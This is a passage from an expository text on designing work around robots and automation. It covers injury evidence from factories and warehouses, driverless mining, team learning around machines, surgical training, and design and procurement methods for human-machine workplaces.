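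In the 2021 survey, however, more robots were associated with more autonomy for workers. Workers may have adapted. The change may also come from who answered, because interviewers used the telephone during the pandemic and reached far more graduates than before.

Even a sound average omits much of what a plant manager needs to know. The survey did not record whether respondents worked with robots, so those who reported less meaning may work beside one or in another department, such as accounts. The sample also excluded people who had lost their jobs and not found new ones. Most importantly, a robot count does not measure how work is organised. A cell whose operators program and repair it counts the same as one whose operators only watch. If autonomy rose by 4% in half of all plants and fell by 6% in the other half, the average would show a 1% decline, and a manager who read only the average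 would not see that there was a choice between the two outcomes.

### Robots and injuries in US industry

Injury records avoid some of the problems of asking people how they feel. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, used 445,562 annual records that US workplaces supplied to the federal safety regulator between 2005 and 2011. They did not know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each local area's exposure from its 1990 industry mix and the national growth of robots in each industry. They used European robot adoption as an instrumental variable.

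The table gives the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers:

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers a year | Average | Effect of more robots |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Injuries leading to days off, restricted work or a transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Injuries leading to days off | 2.15 | +0.13 (not significant) |

Subtracting the last row from the first shows that injuries without days off fell by 1.30 per 100 workers, about a quarter of their average. More serious injuries did not change measurably. Nearly all of the improvement was in manufacturing, where total injuries fell by 28%. The share of people in physically very demanding occupations also dropped by about 6%, which supports the idea that robots took over heavy tasks.

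Gihleb and colleagues found that areas which later gained robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001. The effect in the table is for a large increase in exposure, but actual exposure grew by only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers from 2005 to 2011, which corresponds to 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. The sample also over-represented larger workplaces in hazardous industries.

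Mental health in the same areas got worse. One standard deviation more exposure to robots raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of days people reported poor mental health by 14.9%. These figures include residents who had never worked near a robot, and Gihleb and colleagues suspect that pressure and fear in the local job market caused the increases. In Germany, where robots did not cause disruptive job losses, they found 4% less physically intensive work and 5% less disability, with no significant effect on mental health.

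### Severe and minor injuries in warehouses

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, using injury records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) and 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain.

This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in US manufacturing, probably largely because the machines take over different kinds of tasks. A welding or packing robot in a factory may take over the repetitive movement, whereas in the warehouses, robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks, and people kept the repetitive work.

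George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also describes the researchers' analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites called the work "not physically exhausting" and better than at older sites. They also reported targets that were sometimes two to three times higher, and a more repetitive routine in which some burned out and others "zoned out". In Karasek's terms, physical demands fell while the pace rose, and nothing in the posts suggests that workers gained control over the pace.

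Busy periods provide better evidence about pace. Around events such as Prime Day, sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites than at the others. The sites had the same robots in the weeks before, so the robots' presence alone cannot explain the rise. Heavier demand could account for it, although temporary staff and longer hours may also have contributed.

An example with invented figures shows how severe injuries can fall while strains rise. A warehouse has 100 pickers, who each work 1,600 hours a year. Severe injuries come from walking and lifting, and robots reduce them by 40%. Strains come from reaching for items, and increase in proportion to the number of items picked.

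| | No robots | Robots, fast pace | Robots, moderate pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per picker per hour | 100 | 250 | 150 |
| Severe injuries a year | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Strains a year | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| All injuries a year | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Injuries per million items | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

At the fast pace, the warehouse has fewer severe injuries and fewer injuries per item, but more injuries in total, so a company and a trade union could publish accurate figures that appear to contradict each other. At 150 items per hour, pickers handle 50% more items than they did without robots, and total injuries are no higher than before. The target that managers set therefore determines whether total injuries rise. In practice, strains may increase faster than the number of items handled because tired muscles have less time to recover.

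Sources may disagree about injuries at robotic warehouses partly because they define serious injury differently. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a union coalition's report that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other sites. If the coalition counted people moved to light duty as seriously injured, its figure includes many cases that Burtch and colleagues class as non-severe. The coalition also compared raw rates, although robotic sites may differ from the others in size, products or workload.

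Both counts depend on people reporting their injuries. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that one warehouse offered pizza parties for a run of shifts without incidents, which an employee described as rewards for not reporting. Amazon said in a statement that it had invested more than $1 billion in safety measures that year, partly because of COVID-19. Under-reporting would mostly affect minor injuries, because workers can hide a sore wrist more easily than a broken leg. It is hard to know whether under-reporting is worse at robotic sites.

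### What European workers report

The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey covers 36,644 people in 35 countries. Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, reports in *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* that 3% of the workforce uses collaborative robots. If the share were similar in every country, about 1,100 respondents would use them, or some 30 per country, which is too few to compare their jobs in detail.

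The survey is more useful as a description of the jobs that robots enter. Eurofound reports that physically arduous conditions are becoming less common, but so few people use robots that most of this decline must have other causes. Thirty per cent of workers think they have more skills than their job needs. A company that wants its operators to program and repair robots may therefore find that they already have some of the necessary skills, though workers who feel overskilled cannot necessarily program a robot. The survey also found that 21% of employees have no formal way to express their views at work.

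The newest figures on pace of work cover digital technology as a whole, so they could include both an office worker with a ticketing system and a warehouse picker with a scanner. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, interviewed more than 28,000 workers in spring 2025 for *OSH Pulse 2025* (2025). It later reported that half said digitalisation determined their pace of work, and a quarter said digital tools allocated their tasks or shifts, gave them instructions or helped to supervise their performance.

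### Changed jobs in driverless mines

Driverless haulage removes the job of driving the truck and adds tasks to several others. Mining companies tend to emphasise the control room. The controller's job in Hancock Iron Ore's advertisement sounds active in Karasek's sense, meaning that it combines high demands with high control over the work. But the advertisement gives only the employer's description, and applicants would have to ask the controllers how much they can decide.

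Independent findings come mainly from accident investigators and concern people working in the pit. Water-cart drivers, excavator operators and recovery crews have new things to watch for, and the access rules restrict their movement. Their jobs may therefore have shifted towards high strain at the same mines where controllers gained more interesting work. Investigators visit only after something has gone wrong, so their reports are as one-sided as the advertisement, but biased towards problems.

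People who work near the trucks also need retraining. In the near miss with two trucks, staff thought that waiting trucks had broken down. Former drivers cannot learn to tell the difference from their experience of wet ramps and soft ground.

Retraining drivers as controllers can help only some of them. The companies' 2026 tonnage figure for the 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill does not show what happened to their former drivers. If the trucks ran day and night and the drivers worked the controllers' roster of 12-hour shifts, a week on and a week off, each truck needed four drivers, or 312 in all. If the control room has ten people per shift, which is probably a high estimate, the same roster provides 40 jobs, enough for about one driver in eight. The others would need work in maintenance, in the pit or somewhere else. A control room in Perth is also more than a thousand kilometres from the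 iron ore mines, so it suits drivers with families in the city but excludes those who live near the pit.

To judge a company's claims about retraining, one would need to follow the drivers for several years, including those who left, and record their jobs, pay and health. The number of people who completed a course would not show how many got the work they had trained for.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous work

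Supporters of robots often say that machines take over "dull, dirty, and dangerous" work. The evidence is strongest for dangerous work. Injuries fell in US manufacturing, and severe injuries were less common in robotic warehouses. In a study covered by VoxDev, Luo and colleagues link the rise of industrial robots to safer workplaces in Chinese cities.

Machines also create new dangers. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* describes how a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State, although it had safety sensors for detecting objects. One death does not outweigh a general fall in injuries, but it is relevant to a plant deciding whether people and vehicles should share an aisle.

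There are good examples for *dirty* work, such as painting cars and cleaning sewers, but less evidence of a general effect. Nikolova and colleagues review a study by Antón and colleagues that used European data from 1995 to 2005. It found no effect of robots on the physical environment at work, but did find that work became more intense.

The claim that automation removes dull work is the weakest. The pharmacy assistants went from finding medicines to loading a machine, and some warehouse workers found the job beside the robots more repetitive. But the Dutch cobot operators mostly reported more problem-solving, and many were allowed to deal with the machine's faults, which the pharmacy assistants were not.

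George Mason University reports that Greenwood, one of the researchers in the warehouse study, and his colleagues see a need for careful job design, task rotation and realistic targets. Rotation is hard to arrange because once robots do the walking and lifting, most of the remaining tasks may involve reaching and gripping. A picker who moves to packing after two hours could still be straining the same wrist.

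## Teamwork and learning around machines

Job rotation may do little to reduce strain on a picker's wrist, but it teaches workers each other's jobs. A team with that knowledge can solve problems that would otherwise go to a supervisor. Sociotechnical designers rely on this shared knowledge when they set up self-regulating groups.

### Why a group can correct more

Trist argued that such groups can usually control more kinds of disturbance than individuals who answer separately to a supervisor. In the passage that Grote and colleagues quote, he added that the more of the important disturbances a group controls, the better its results and the more satisfied its members.

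This example uses invented figures and assumes that the frame-welding plant has not yet bought its driverless vehicles. Four operators run the store, the two robot cells and a forklift that carries parts between them. Twenty disturbances occur per shift. Eight affect only the position where they start, such as a mislabelled box in the store. Nine start at one position and cause trouble at another, as when the store sends out bent tubes and the welds fail. Three need help from outside the plant.

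If each operator answers separately to the shift leader, the operators correct the eight local disturbances and the shift leader handles the other 12. If the operators work as a group, they correct 17 and leave three for the shift leader. At ten minutes per case, the shift leader's share falls from two hours to half an hour. The group corrects more because the person at the robot cell can go straight to the storekeeper, who can check the remaining tubes before more of them go out.

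This assumes that the storekeeper wants to help. On the conventional coal face, men had little reason to help other groups, because each group was paid for its own task. The group also needs the authority to hold back a delivery, and its members must understand enough of each other's work. Trist did not expect everyone to learn everything, and thought a group could find a place for people who preferred a narrower job. Supervisors would look after supplies and outside contacts and leave the daily work to the group.

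Such teams often do not last. Trist reports that one very large organisation had 90 work teams over a ten-year period, but only two still existed when his research centre studied them. Layoffs had broken up some teams. Others, however profitable, faded after the person who had started them left, because the rest of the organisation did not support them.

### When a machine takes one place in the chain

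Suppose the plant replaces the forklift and its driver with driverless vehicles. The driver used to visit every position several times an hour, and might notice bent tubes while loading them or mention that a cell was running out of wire. The vehicles deliver bent tubes without detecting them. If the group relied on the driver to notice or report five of the nine disturbances that cross positions, it now corrects 12 disturbances per shift instead of 17, until someone else starts to notice what the driver noticed. It also has one fewer person to help where work piles up.

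A machine can also link jobs that people used to do in parallel. *Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (Barrett, 2011) describes how this happened at two UK hospital pharmacies that bought dispensing robots. The earlier example of assistants who ended up loading a robot comes from this study, which is based on 41 interviews and 20 days of observation. Before the pharmacies had robots, the assistants restocked the shelves and filled orders for the wards, while technicians and pharmacists prepared medicines for individual patients. They all used the same shelves, where they met and saw each other work.

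Pharmacists and technicians had helped to plan the robot's installation, but assistants had not. The robot's arm handled one item at a time, so everybody now had to wait for it. The software put patients' prescriptions first, ward orders second and restocking last, but a single large order could still block the arm. When an assistant requested 40 packs of an eye ointment for a clinic, patients' prescriptions had to wait. A pharmacist and the chief technician then limited orders to nine of any item. This removed the delay to prescriptions but gave the assistants more work, because they had to collect larger quantities by hand.

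A group that included the assistants might have found a better answer, such as running bulk orders early in the morning. One pharmacy did something similar for restocking, by having an assistant start at seven instead of nine. But only pharmacists and technicians could change the software. Barrett finds that relations between the three occupations developed in different directions:

| Occupations | Relation | What happened |
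|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists and technicians | Cooperation | Technicians learned to look after the robot, and pharmacists had more time for patients and research |
| Pharmacists and assistants | Neglect | Pharmacists overlooked the assistants' difficulties until late in the project |
| Technicians and assistants | Strain | Technicians controlled access to the robot, jumped the queue and supervised the loading |

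The robot sometimes delivered the wrong medicine after the supplier added a longer feed belt. The cause seemed to be in the software, but technicians and pharmacists assumed that a person was at fault and watched the assistants load the robot. Nobody solved the problem during the study.

Overall, both pharmacies became more efficient and made fewer dispensing errors. A manager who looked only at those figures would have missed the strain between the occupations. The two pharmacies had the same chief pharmacist and shared staff and software fixes, so their similar experiences are not independent evidence.

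A team may also compensate for a machine's faults so well that few people notice. Beane's *Operating in the shadows* compared surgery using well-maintained robots with surgery using an unreliable one. Patients did just as well with the unreliable robot because the surgical teams did extra work that others often overlooked or undervalued. A hospital that judged the robot by patient outcomes would have had no reason to repair it.

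### The common-aim argument

Moniz doubts that a machine can take a person's place in a work group at all. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who designs a workplace where people and autonomous machines work together needs a strategy for the work group.
2. A work group needs a common aim.
3. People and autonomous machines cannot have a common aim.
4. It is therefore not rationally possible to design such a workplace.

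The third premise seems right for the machines in this field. A vehicle carries out orders that reflect somebody's aims, but it does not care whether a hospital gets its bed frames. The second premise is less certain, because people often work together with different aims. In the pharmacies, pharmacists wanted more time on the wards, technicians wanted recognition as professionals, and many assistants had chosen the work because they could do it on their own. The medicines still went out, though the assistants suffered from the lack of a common aim.

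Research on human-machine teams challenges the first premise. It treats working together as coordination, which requires only that people and machines can predict each other's actions and redirect each other. Johnson and colleagues' interdependence analysis is based on similar requirements. Machines can also direct people, as when a vehicle's request for help brings an operator to the right aisle.

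Barrett's study offers some support for this reply. The supplier's original software accepted requests but did not confirm whether an item was in stock. Pharmacists asked for a version that did, and they and the technicians came to see the robot as another "team member". The new version made the robot's responses more useful but did not give it any aims. The assistants still had a terminal that accepted their orders but gave no response, and they did not describe the robot in such friendly terms.

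But predictability and direction only help in situations that somebody foresaw. A driver who knew that the frames were for a hospital might hold back a crooked one without being told to, while a vehicle will deliver it unless a sensor or a person intervenes. Moniz's conclusion is too strong, since people can coordinate with machines that have no aims, but he is right that a machine cannot replace a member of a self-regulating group. If a company counts the vehicle as a fifth member of a team of four, it will probably leave too few people to notice problems that nobody foresaw.

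### Machines described as teammates

Calling a machine a teammate can also hide who is responsible for its work. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that took part in the chats and documents of more than 20 office teams at a large technology company. They interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. One participant noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues stopped responding because they assumed someone was dealing with it.

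Qadri and colleagues argue that calling an agent a "teammate" makes it unclear who is accountable, because teamwork normally relies on people who care about their reputation and can feel shame. They suggest that reliability, predictability and a clear chain of responsibility might replace personal trust. They also object to calling the agent a tool, because it starts tasks without being asked.

The comparison with physical equipment is limited because the agent's mistakes mostly wasted time, while a vehicle's mistakes can injure someone. But factory workers can misread a signal in the same way. If a stopped vehicle shows "help requested" on a screen, four operators may each assume that another has gone. The plant can prevent this by having whoever accepts the call put their name next to it. Once that is in place, giving the vehicle a nickname probably does little harm.

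### When robots bring people together or isolate them

*The Human Side of Robotics* (Argote, Goodman and Schkade, 1983), one of the earliest field studies, reports that workers on every shift at a metalworking plant named its first robot. The researchers visited the plant about two and a half months before and after the robot went into use. They interviewed 37 workers from the department on the first visit and 25 of them on the second, along with about 30 supervisors, engineers and others.

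Workers' opinions of the robot became less favourable with experience. Before it arrived, 11% expected it to make accidents more likely, and afterwards 29% thought it had. They were also more likely to say that it raised costs and lowered quality, although most still thought it increased productivity. People in a neighbouring department, who had only watched the robot, changed their minds in a similar way, so direct contact with it cannot be the whole explanation. Argote and colleagues did not compare these opinions with the company's records, so the workers may have been wrong about costs or accidents.

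Only three people operated the robot, one on each shift. It spared them heavy lifting, and they were about as satisfied with most aspects of their jobs as before. But they felt more pressure, partly because they were responsible for an expensive new machine and partly because they compared themselves with the robot, which took no breaks. They also talked less with colleagues, and one of them said, "I'm isolated now."

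In *Robots as a Place for Socializing*, Cheon, Schneiders and colleagues (2022) studied a Danish manufacturer while it introduced two collaborative robots. They visited the company for three months in 2021 and interviewed six operators, most of them more than once. The operators said they talked, laughed and helped each other more than before, even though there were fewer of them.

| | Metalworking plant, 1981 | Danish manufacturer, 2021 |
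|---|---|---|
| Machines | One robot that served two milling machines | Two collaborative robots |
| Layout | Unchanged | A 60-metre line became a cell a few metres across |
| People | One robot operator per shift | Three operators per shift instead of four |
| Demands on attention | Operators had to concentrate to keep the robot running | The robots kept working during short breaks |
| Talk with nearby colleagues | Less | More |
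| Contact with technicians | More | Frequent by day, little or none at night |

The comparison suggests that the effect depends on how close together operators work and how much attention they can spare. The operators in 1981 still worked near the same people but were too occupied to pay attention to them. The Danish operators had been too far apart to talk to more than one or two colleagues, and the new layout brought them within earshot. A company might therefore have achieved much of the improvement by moving the workstations closer together, without buying robots.

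The Danish result may not last. The company planned to reduce each crew from three people to two, and operators already worried about who their one remaining colleague would be. The robots were also new enough that people talked about them. Cheon and colleagues note that the company was growing and had no need to lay people off. They also note that they arrived too late to observe work on the old line.

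Contact within each crew did not ensure that knowledge passed between crews. None of the operators had formal training. The day shift learned from an outside firm's technicians, who had usually left by the time the night shift began. Operators passed on news of faults by word of mouth when the shifts changed, so a night operator might learn that a robot had failed but not how to fix it. Eventually, one evening operator and one night operator moved temporarily to the day shift to learn, and the crews began to hold meetings. The supervisors sat a few metres away behind a glass wall, yet operators spoke of "going up" to see them and wished they would come down and take an interest.

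### How newcomers lose practice

Surgical trainees have a similar difficulty, even with an expert in the room. In open surgery, a senior surgeon needs other people's hands, so trainees learn by helping and gradually take over more of the operation. With a robot, one surgeon can control four arms and the camera, as *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* points out, and needs less help from residents (doctors training in a specialty). Somebody now has to decide to provide the practice that residents used to get by helping.

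*Shadow Learning* (2018), by Matt Beane, compares how surgical residents learn open and robotic surgery, using a two-year field study at five sites and interviews at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. The approved way of learning worked well in open surgery and failed in robotic surgery. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery, which would reduce 200 hours of hands-on work to between 10 and 20.

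Trainees also lose more practice after a mistake in robotic surgery than in open surgery. One resident told Beane that when a surgeon takes back the robot's controls, they take them back completely. The trainee is left to think about the error, whereas in open surgery they would still have something useful to do (Medical Xpress, 2018).

A minority of residents became competent anyway, through what Beane calls *shadow learning*. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed away from the operating table, although their teachers valued realistic practice. They operated close to the limit of their ability, with little of the expert supervision that the rules required. Hospitals neither punished nor prohibited any of this. Beane links these habits to surgeons with very narrow skills and to a shortage of experts relative to demand.

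The study explains well how practice disappears, but the figure of ten to twenty times is a spoken estimate, and teaching has changed since. Some hospitals use dual consoles, which let a trainee and a senior surgeon share control of the robot. All the residents and senior surgeons Zhao interviewed considered such consoles necessary to get the most out of teaching with the robot. Most thought residents soon stop learning much from assisting at the bedside. CU Anschutz describes a yearly simulator course for senior residents, one of whom said console time was hard to get in routine care.

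The frame-welding plant would have the same problem with dispatching. Before the software, a newcomer could make all 240 decisions in a shift while an experienced colleague watched. With the complementary design, software proposes the routine choices, and only 16 exceptions per shift need a person from the start. Even a newcomer who handled every exception would need 15 shifts to make as many decisions as they could previously make in one. The exceptions would also be the hardest decisions, and newcomers would no longer make the easy ones that used to prepare people for them.

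### Design choices

Protected practice is the most direct remedy. Half an hour of manual dispatching per shift keeps experienced operators ready for a failure and gives a newcomer practice on 14 routine loads. But if a newcomer takes every session for a month, the other operators get no practice that month, so the plant may need a second session while it trains someone. It should also schedule the sessions in advance, because otherwise they will depend on whether a busy colleague is willing to hand over the controls, as they did for the surgical residents.

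Rotation gives people practice on more machines and keeps a plant from depending on one person. At the metalworking plant, an operator's absence disrupted production because nobody else on the shift could run the robot, and Argote and colleagues recommend training backups. If each operator is away for one shift in 20, a robot with only one trained operator has nobody to run it in one shift in 20. With two operators whose absences are unrelated, that falls to one shift in 400. Backups need regular turns at the robot, or they will forget how to run it before someone is ill. Rotation between shifts also lets night operators learn from the technicians by spending a week on days.

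A shared display could have shown the pharmacy assistants how many orders were ahead of theirs. It could also show a night crew which faults the day crew had and how they fixed them. Cheon and colleagues caution that fault-reporting software may give operators less reason to talk to each other. The concern is fair, but at night there may be nobody to ask. A display also will not help people who lack permission to act on what it shows, as with the assistants, who could already see when the robot had jammed.

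People also need somewhere to meet once machines have taken over the shared work. In the pharmacies, the robots took over part of the stock from the shelves where everyone used to meet, and they stood between the front and the back of the room. A plant can move workstations closer together or pay for crews to overlap at the change of shift. A ten-minute overlap for the four operators, at €40 an hour each, costs about €27. If downtime in one cell costs €100 an hour, the overlap pays for itself if it prevents 16 minutes of downtime. Ten minutes is enough to pass on a warning about a faulty reel of wire, but probably not to teach someone how to repair the robot.

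## How the design is carried out and who takes part

Most decisions about how people work around machines become more expensive to change as a project proceeds, yet the people who will run the machines often join late. Moving two workstations closer together costs almost nothing while they exist only on a floor plan. After electricians have wired them and engineers have mapped the vehicles' routes, the same move may stop production for a weekend.

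### The stages of a project

OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, divides the design of a work system into orientation, analysis, design, implementation and evaluation. A company that buys its machines from a supplier also has to go through procurement and a trial. At the frame-welding plant, the project might look like this:

| Stage | What people decide | Who usually decides | What is expensive to change afterwards |
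|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to automate | The problem to solve, the budget, the promised savings | Senior managers | The savings target, and any job cuts it assumes |
| Analysis of existing work | Which tasks, disturbances and know-how matter | Engineers and ergonomists, with operators if someone asks them | Knowledge that nobody recorded before staff left |
| Alternative designs | Division of tasks, layout, crew size | The project team | The layout, once building work starts |
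| Procurement | Supplier, specifications, access to settings, service terms | Buyers, engineers and lawyers | Passwords, software and everything else in the contract |
| Trial | Whether the design works with real people and loads | The supplier and the project team | Faults that the plant has accepted by signing off |
| Start-up | Training, rosters, output targets | Production managers and shift leaders | Habits, and expectations about output |
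| Revision | Which problems to fix | Managers, operators and the supplier | Whatever the contract still locks |

Managers can rule out good designs before anyone has studied the work. If they justify the vehicles by promising to cut each crew from four operators to three, the project team can hardly propose a design that needs four, even if that design would save more in downtime than the fourth operator costs.

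The analysis costs little, but the team has to do it while the plant still has a forklift driver to ask which faults a driver notices between stations. The University of Queensland reports that staff at the Northparkes mine in Australia, who were preparing for self-driving underground loaders, found that the change would affect every task underground. Nobody could enter or pass through a section where the loaders were working, so even people whose jobs didn't involve loading had to plan around them.

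In the design stage, OSHwiki recommends settling the overall division of tasks before the details of screens and controls, and testing the design at every step, on paper if necessary. Gajšek (2026), in *Designing Hybrid Human-Machine Workplaces*, notes that in practice one department often plans the factory layout while another plans the workstations in separate software, and neither considers the workers properly until a costly redesign is necessary. She describes a simulation of a washing-machine assembly line that combines layout and workstation planning. It generates a worker's movements from a description of the task and estimates the time and physical strain. Such a simulation can reveal that a shelf is too high, but not whether the worker will be allowed to stop the line.

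The plant made its most expensive mistake during procurement, when it accepted a single password for all the fault menus. Suppose the supplier would have included separate access for operators at no charge during the tender, but wants €8,000 to add it after delivery. Adding that charge to the cost of training the operators would lengthen the payback time from 19 weeks to 79, and a manager might reasonably decide to leave the menus locked.

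Trials can reveal problems that designers did not notice in the drawings. In OSHwiki's example, designers made the cab of a new tram spacious so that an instructor could ride along. During the first pilot runs, passengers wandered into the instructor's space and distracted the instructor, so the team added a door. Adding a door to a pilot tram takes much less work than refitting a fleet.

Output usually drops at start-up. The University of Queensland warns that mines introducing self-driving loaders should expect this, and reports that some took several attempts and others gave up. It therefore calls for a strong mandate from company leaders. Without one, a production manager who is behind target has a strong incentive to cut training first.

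People keep revising the design for as long as the machines run. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that sociotechnical systems are never complete, and that managers' rules take effect only as far as people adopt them in everyday work. At Northparkes, dust on the cameras and scanners kept stopping the loaders. While the manufacturer's designers were still looking into a cleaning device, the crews worked out a way to dump water on the sensors.

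### Three procedures

The Swiss method KOMPASS, whose criteria for good jobs were discussed under task allocation, also has a procedure, which Grote and colleagues divide into four phases. First, the company organises the project. Second, experts analyse the existing work systems. Third, the design team reflects on its approach to the new system. Fourth, the team derives the design requirements.

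The third phase is unusual because team members might have to state their views on people and automation openly before anyone draws a layout. The engineer might say that people cause most faults and that the plant should automate whatever it can, while the technician may disagree. Grote and colleagues are similarly careful with their own convictions, because pressing a method's values on a team can provoke resistance that nobody can overcome. The fourth phase turns the discussion into requirements for the equipment, such as "operators can change a route without the supplier's password".

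Integral Organizational Renewal (IOR), a Dutch method that builds on the work of Ulbo de Sitter, covers the whole organisation and fixes the order of the steps:

1. Design the *production structure* from the top down. The designers split the flow of orders into parallel streams, divide each stream into segments and form a self-managing team for each segment.
2. Design the *control structure* from the bottom up. Each team gets every decision it can handle. Only what is left over goes to the department, and then to the top of the company.
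3. Design the information systems and the process technology last, to suit the teams and their decisions.

De Sitter's example is a company that makes tables and chairs. It can have one sales department, one design office and one workshop for both products, or two independent streams that each sell, design and make one product. The choice limits what anyone can control later, since a team that makes only chair legs can't decide much about chairs.

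Under this method, the frame-welding plant might assign one robot cell, two operators and part of the store to bed frames, and the same again to table frames. Each pair of operators would set its own priorities, clear its own stoppages and check its own welds. The shift leader would decide who uses the dispatch bay when both pairs need it. The plant would specify its vehicles and software only after dividing the work this way, and it might find that it needs fewer than ten vehicles.

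Parallel streams keep a disturbance from spreading, but they lose the benefits of pooling. If the bed-frame cell breaks down, the other cell can take on its work only if it has the right programs and clamps. Two pairs of operators also cover for each other less easily than a group of four. IOR seems better suited to a factory with hundreds of workers, where each stream has enough people to cover an absence.

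The order of the steps addresses the old complaint that technology comes first. But a company rarely starts with an empty hall. The plant already owns two robot cells, and its designers can't judge which streams are practical without some idea of what vehicles can do, so they would have to go through the three steps more than once.

*Cognitive work analysis*, which grew out of Jens Rasmussen's research, starts from the limits on the work. An observer who records how people work now learns only about existing machines and about events that happened to occur. A designer who prescribes the right way of working covers only the cases that somebody foresaw. This method instead maps what the purpose, the surroundings and the available abilities allow, and leaves people to find a way within those limits. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) sets out its five dimensions, which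 could apply to the plant as follows:

| Dimension | Question | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What is the system for, and what do its surroundings allow? | Sound frames, on time, within the limits of the aisles and the safety rules |
| Activity | What has to happen in situations that recur? | A cell that is running short has to get parts |
| Strategies | In what ways could it happen? | By vehicle, by hand truck, or from a larger stock beside the cell |
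| Social organisation | Who or what could do it? | The software, any operator, the technician |
| Competencies | What abilities would that take? | Recognising a pallet; knowing which aisle clogs up |

The first three dimensions deliberately leave open whether a person or a machine does the work, because some tasks cannot be foreseen. For example, software finds the fastest route for an ambulance, a dispatcher overhears that a road is blocked and suggests a detour, and the driver, on reaching the blockage, sees a way round it across a golf course. The software then calculates a new route from there. Nobody could have allocated the golf course crossing in advance, but a designer can make sure that the driver is free to leave the route and that the software can recalculate when this happens.

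The weakness of the approach is that it leaves a very large number of possibilities and doesn't determine which to use. Designers have used parts of it to design teams for maritime surveillance aircraft, and in experiments people performed better with displays based on some of its concepts than with conventional ones. No one had demonstrated the approach for self-organising groups of people and AI systems when the 2023 paper appeared.

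The locked fault menus show how the procedures differ. A KOMPASS analysis would lead to a requirement that operators have access. Under IOR, the team would be assigned simple repairs and would therefore need access. Cognitive work analysis would include the operator among those who could make the repair and show that only the contract prevents it. These procedures help most if they are carried out before anyone signs the contract.

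Grote and colleagues say that KOMPASS and IOR lead to very similar results, but they infer this from the methods' shared assumptions and don't report a trial of both in comparable plants. They find KOMPASS better for analysing tasks and IOR better for finding solutions, particularly where tasks meet, so they combined the two in one tool. For a plant with six people on a shift, the KOMPASS criteria and a few afternoons of discussion are probably enough. A mine or an emergency service, where events regularly depart from the plan, has more reason to do the longer analysis.

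### Requirements in the purchase

Mining companies learned to use purchasing in this way because they kept having to retrofit new equipment such as haul trucks. According to a paper in the AusIMM conference proceedings, this led several of them to set up the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table in 2006. Manufacturers treat each request as a special order when every customer asks for something different, and they welcomed the chance to deal with an industry that had agreed on what it wanted.

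In 2012 the group introduced a common procedure for purchases. The manufacturer lists every task in operating and maintaining the machine. It then rates how often people do each task and how badly each of 20 unwanted events, such as a fall or a collision, could hurt them. A team works through the tasks with the highest scores. The team must include operators and maintenance workers from the mining companies, because the manufacturer's own service staff may not know how people really do the job on site. The buyer receives the results with the machine's other documents.

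For example, someone at the plant has to free a blocked vehicle many times a shift. If another vehicle could hit that person and cause an injury that requires time off work, and this might happen several times in the machine's life but less than once a year, the risk counts as high under the procedure. Warnings and training are not enough for high risks, so the supplier has to look for a change to the machine itself.

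Pazell (2018), in *Good work design*, tested these mining tools on two pieces of road-construction equipment, an asphalt truck and a bitumen trailer. The review of the truck identified hazards that nobody had noted before. This suggests the procedure can be used outside mining, although two vehicles are too few to show how often it finds something new. In a presentation on the round table, Pazell advises buyers to define problems instead of specifying solutions. For example, if a buyer writes that a person must be able to free a vehicle without stepping into another one's path, instead of demanding a red button on the left side, the supplier may offer a better idea.

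The mining procedure deals with injuries and health, and a machine can pass it and still leave its operator with nothing to do. The University of Queensland goes further and wants suppliers to provide a plan covering staffing, personnel, training, human factors engineering, safety and health. A plant could also write the quality of the job into the tender, with a test for each requirement:

| Aim | Requirement in the tender | Test before the final payment |
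|---|---|---|
| Authority | Operators can change routes and priorities; safety settings stay locked | An operator sends a vehicle round a blocked aisle |
| Understanding | The display names the obstacle and the vehicle's next move | Operators who weren't on the project explain ten staged stops |
| Safe takeover | A stopped vehicle stays stopped until someone releases it | The tester cuts the network and restores it |
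| Practice | The plant can dispatch by hand for part of any shift | A crew dispatches 14 loads, then hands back to the software |

The tests matter because a supplier can agree to "a clear display" without changing anything. But a specification binds only the supplier. If the shift leader forbids operators to change the routes, the plant will have paid for a function that nobody uses.

### Designing with workers

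Workers who join a project early have to judge a machine that doesn't exist yet. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Organization* (2011), a text written in the 1990s, describes this as one of the main difficulties and adds that users rarely influence the technology itself. They usually take part later, when the company is deciding how to introduce it.

Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic capabilities framework*, try to make the early conversation easier by giving workers and engineers a shared vocabulary. Their project began at an aviation organisation where skilled workers do heavy metalwork and assembly. The framework describes what a robot can do in a task, without the hardware, in three layers:

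- *analysis*: sensing, reasoning, changing behaviour
- *planning*: handling goals, learning, making decisions
- *interacting*: moving, communicating, manipulating objects

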